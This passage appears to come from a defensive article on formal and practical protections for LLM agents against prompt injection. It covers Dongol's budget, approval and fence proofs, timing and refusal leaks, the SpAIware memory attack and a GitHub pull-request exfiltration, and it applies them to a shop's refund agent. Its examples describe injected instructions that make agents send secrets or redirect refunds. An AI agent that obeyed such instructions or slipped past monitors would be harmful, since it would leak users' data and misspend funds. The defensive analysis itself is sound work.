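Dongol applies the definition to 25 small agents and checks the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Claude Code helped write the proofs, but that matters little because every step was checked. Isabelle/HOL can't confirm that the definitions describe real agents accurately.

### Who uses the budget first

In two of the examples, an agent may send only one message per run. In Budget Race, the agent's plan is to read Alice's calendar and a reset code, read an email, and send the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The attacker's email is a meeting request that also asks for the reset code. The model obeys this instruction before the agent reaches the planned reply. The injected call sends the code and uses up the budget, so the monitor refuses the planned reply. Dongol describes this as "whoever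 calls first wins". The agent stays within its limit of one message but sends the reset code instead of the calendar.

In Budget First, the plan sends the calendar before it reads the email. The planned message uses up the budget before the model has seen any outside text, so the monitor refuses every message an injection later requests. The agent is relatively secure against any injection that tries to send messages, whatever they contain. The proof doesn't cover other tools. For instance, if the attacker can see requests to the inbox, an injection could make the agent put a secret in one.

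The same race can occur under the shop's limit of one refund per request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on her kettle, and the agent reads a hostile tracking page that tells it to refund a stranger's order. If the agent follows the page first, that refund uses up the limit and the runtime blocks hers. The shop can't adopt the sequence in Budget First, because it doesn't know whom to refund until the agent has read an email.

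### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approval can have the same weakness. In Dongol's Tool Approval example, an assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the plan sends it. Her approval permits the next use of the send tool with any content. If the model follows an injected instruction after she approves and before the reply goes out, the injected call can send private data instead. That call also uses up the approval, so the assistant never sends her reply.

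In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact content of the message. The monitor refuses an injected call unless it would send exactly the reply she approved. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing he shouldn't, and Alice's replies still go out. The proof covers every injection that tries to send messages, provided the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever.

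An attacker who can measure time may still learn whether a private text equals the approved reply. Suppose the injection tells the agent to send the private text, and the model tries to do so just before the approved reply is due. Normally the two differ, so the monitor refuses the injected call and the reply leaves on schedule. If they are identical, the monitor allows the injected call and the message leaves one step earlier. This matters little if the secret is a long random password, since a match is very unlikely, but it could reveal a setting whose value is either "yes" or "no".

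Refusals can leak information too. In another example, the monitor allows the agent to fetch only a newsletter's web address. An attacker can inject instructions to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. If the attacker can see whether the newsletter was fetched, they learn the secret, even though the permitted address contains no private data.

At the shop, approving a tool would permit one refund of any kind, while approving a call would permit a $40 refund to the card that paid for the kettle. This matters because many attacks use the right tool. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill, and a hostile message that substitutes another account. The agent still calls the expected payment tool, so only checking the account number can stop the payment. The tests in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared each proposed action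 and resource with what the task authorised. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't generally detect misuse of a permitted action on a permitted resource, or an agent repeating a legitimate payment.

European payment rules already require something like call approval. The code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and payee she sees, and changing either invalidates the code. Agent software often falls short of this. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested whether eight approval mechanisms keep an approval tied to the exact action. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In the failures, something with access to the paused run, such as a later step of the program, could change the action after it was approved.

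The approver also has to see the exact action. In the same study, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action. When trusted code displayed the actual arguments, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The shop's LLM reviewer should therefore receive the refund call itself, with the agent's explanation marked as untrusted or left out.

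An approval should work only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that a single-use token doesn't guarantee this. If the agent retries after an unclear response, the runtime may issue a new token for the same approval, and the action may happen twice. The remedy is a lasting record of the approved action and how often it may happen, shared by every process that can carry it out. Changing the permissions can bring the problem back. In one *Agenra* (2026) experiment, raising an agent's message quota kept all its existing workflows running but also permitted a second approved message.

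### Taking tools away before the agent reads

A fence, in Dongol's terms, is a rule that revokes tools when the agent first reads outside text. The fence theorem states that if the monitor revokes every tool an injection can call at that moment, and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure. This holds for every plan, whatever the injections say. It has these conditions:

- Each injection produces a single tool call. An injection that runs a small program could instead change a value that the plan later sends.
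- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages he receives, but not their timing. The definition compares only runs in which he receives the same number of messages between reads, so it can overlook a leak through the number itself.
- A trusted program carries out the plan, and every tool call and every reading of outside text goes through the monitor.
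- The attacker can't see refused calls, and he can't write to the sources that the plan trusts.

The basic theorem covers runs that end. An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back for each email. The theorem extends to such an agent if the model can't obey injections forever and if the monitor returns the tools only in a fresh session, which clears everything the model has kept from earlier outside text.

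How well an agent is protected from injections depends on when it gives up its send tool. One of Dongol's agents reads an email, then a secret, and then gives up the tool, so an injection can make it send the secret before the tool is gone. Another gives up the tool between reading the email and reading the secret, but it can still leak whatever it remembers from earlier sessions. Only an agent that gives up the tool before it reads the email is safe against every injected call.

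An attack can also get past the fence through memory. In SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, a hostile page made the system store an instruction in its long-term memory, which every later conversation loaded. The instruction then made ChatGPT send out the user's messages in image URLs. In Dongol's model of this attack, the fence fails because it treats the stored memory as trusted and returns the tools too early. Treating the memory as outside text fixes this.

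With a fence, the agent can't use the revoked tools after reading, even for legitimate work. In another reported attack, a hostile issue on GitHub made an agent publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A fence would have blocked that pull request, but it would also have blocked a legitimate one that fixed the problem described in the issue. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same fence and loses the same tools. Even a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so an operator has to measure separately how many tasks the agent completes.

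At the shop, a fence would have much the same effect as the rule that David C passes on, because the agent would lose its refund and reply tools as soon as it read a customer's email. The agent could still draft a refund for an employee to issue, which may be reasonable for large refunds.

### What carries over to ordinary agents

Dongol's proofs don't cover agents like the shop's, whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent for comparison. The proofs also exclude tools whose answers depend on the call, such as the courier's tracking service, which chooses its reply after seeing the parcel number the agent sends.

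The definition covers only leaks, even for agents with a fixed plan. An undeserved $40 refund reveals nothing about the shop's private data, so a monitor that allows it can still count as relatively secure. The shop therefore needs its refund rules regardless of what the theorem guarantees about secrets.

The failures carry over to ordinary agents better than the guarantees do. The Budget Race attack needs only a limit on the number of messages and a model that obeys an injected instruction at the wrong moment. An ordinary agent meets both conditions, and its freedom to choose its own calls makes the attack easier. The same is true of an approval that permits any use of a tool.

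If the runtime has revoked a tool, the agent can't use it, whether a plan or a model chooses the calls. But there is no proof that the remaining tools leak nothing beyond what the task requires. For example, an agent without its send tool might still put a secret into a search query.

Exact approval works for ordinary agents too, because the runtime can compare a proposed call with an approved one regardless of why the model proposed it. In Agent libOS, Zhang uses this for sensitive data that an agent tries to send outside. A person's approval covers one recipient, one exact piece of content and one use, and it expires at a deadline. If the runtime can't determine whether the message went out, it treats the approval as used. Zhang doesn't claim a general proof that such an agent leaks nothing.

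The shop could combine these ideas. Before the agent reads anything beyond the customer's email, the runtime could fetch the order that her login permits and set the amount and card for the only refund it will allow. It could also allow the reply to go only to the address on her account. A hostile tracking page could then not redirect the refund or replace it with another. The page could still make the agent issue that refund when she had only asked about a delivery date, so the runtime should offer the refund only if she has selected "request a refund" in a form.

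Several of Dongol's design rules fit this arrangement. The shop should control what the agent reads as well as what it does, start a fresh session for each customer, and have the agent give outsiders the same neutral answer whenever it refuses an action. If the agent told a stranger "this order belongs to another customer", the refusal would confirm that the order exists.

### Which control limits which harm

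The table applies to the shop's cap of $0.50 per request with reservation, its rule check on refunds and replies, and an LLM reviewer that reads the customer's email, the proposed action and the order record. "Bounded" means the harm can't exceed a known amount while the control works as designed. "Reduced" means the control makes the harm smaller or less likely but doesn't guarantee a limit.

| Harm | Budget cap | Rule check | LLM reviewer |
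|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Bounded: the runtime refuses any call that could take the request past $0.50. | Untouched: repeating an order lookup breaks no refund or reply rule. | Untouched: order lookups don't go to the reviewer. |
| Spending induced by an attacker | Bounded at $0.50 per request, but not across requests. | Untouched: a padded tool result can lead to calls that are all permitted. | Untouched: the reviewer judges actions, not their token cost, and each review adds a cent. |
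| Forbidden refund, such as $120 | Untouched: the proposal costs about a cent. | Bounded at zero: the code blocks it, provided that every refund passes the check and the facts come from the order record. | Reduced: the reviewer may notice the violation, but it sometimes makes mistakes. |
| Permitted but fraudulent refund, such as $40 for an intact kettle | Untouched: one cheap call is enough. | Bounded at the price paid, up to $100 per order, but not prevented. | Reduced if the customer never asked for a refund. Untouched if she lies convincingly about the damage. |
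| Leaked secret | Untouched: one short message can reveal all of it. | Reduced: code can fix the recipient and block known addresses, but it can miss a disguised or partial secret. | Reduced: the reviewer may recognise a disguised secret, but it can miss one or fall for hostile text. |
| Harm split over many requests | Untouched: every email starts with a new $0.50. | Bounded for refunds if the rules include a total across requests, such as $2,500 a day. Otherwise untouched. | Untouched: the reviewer sees one request at a time, and each may look legitimate. |
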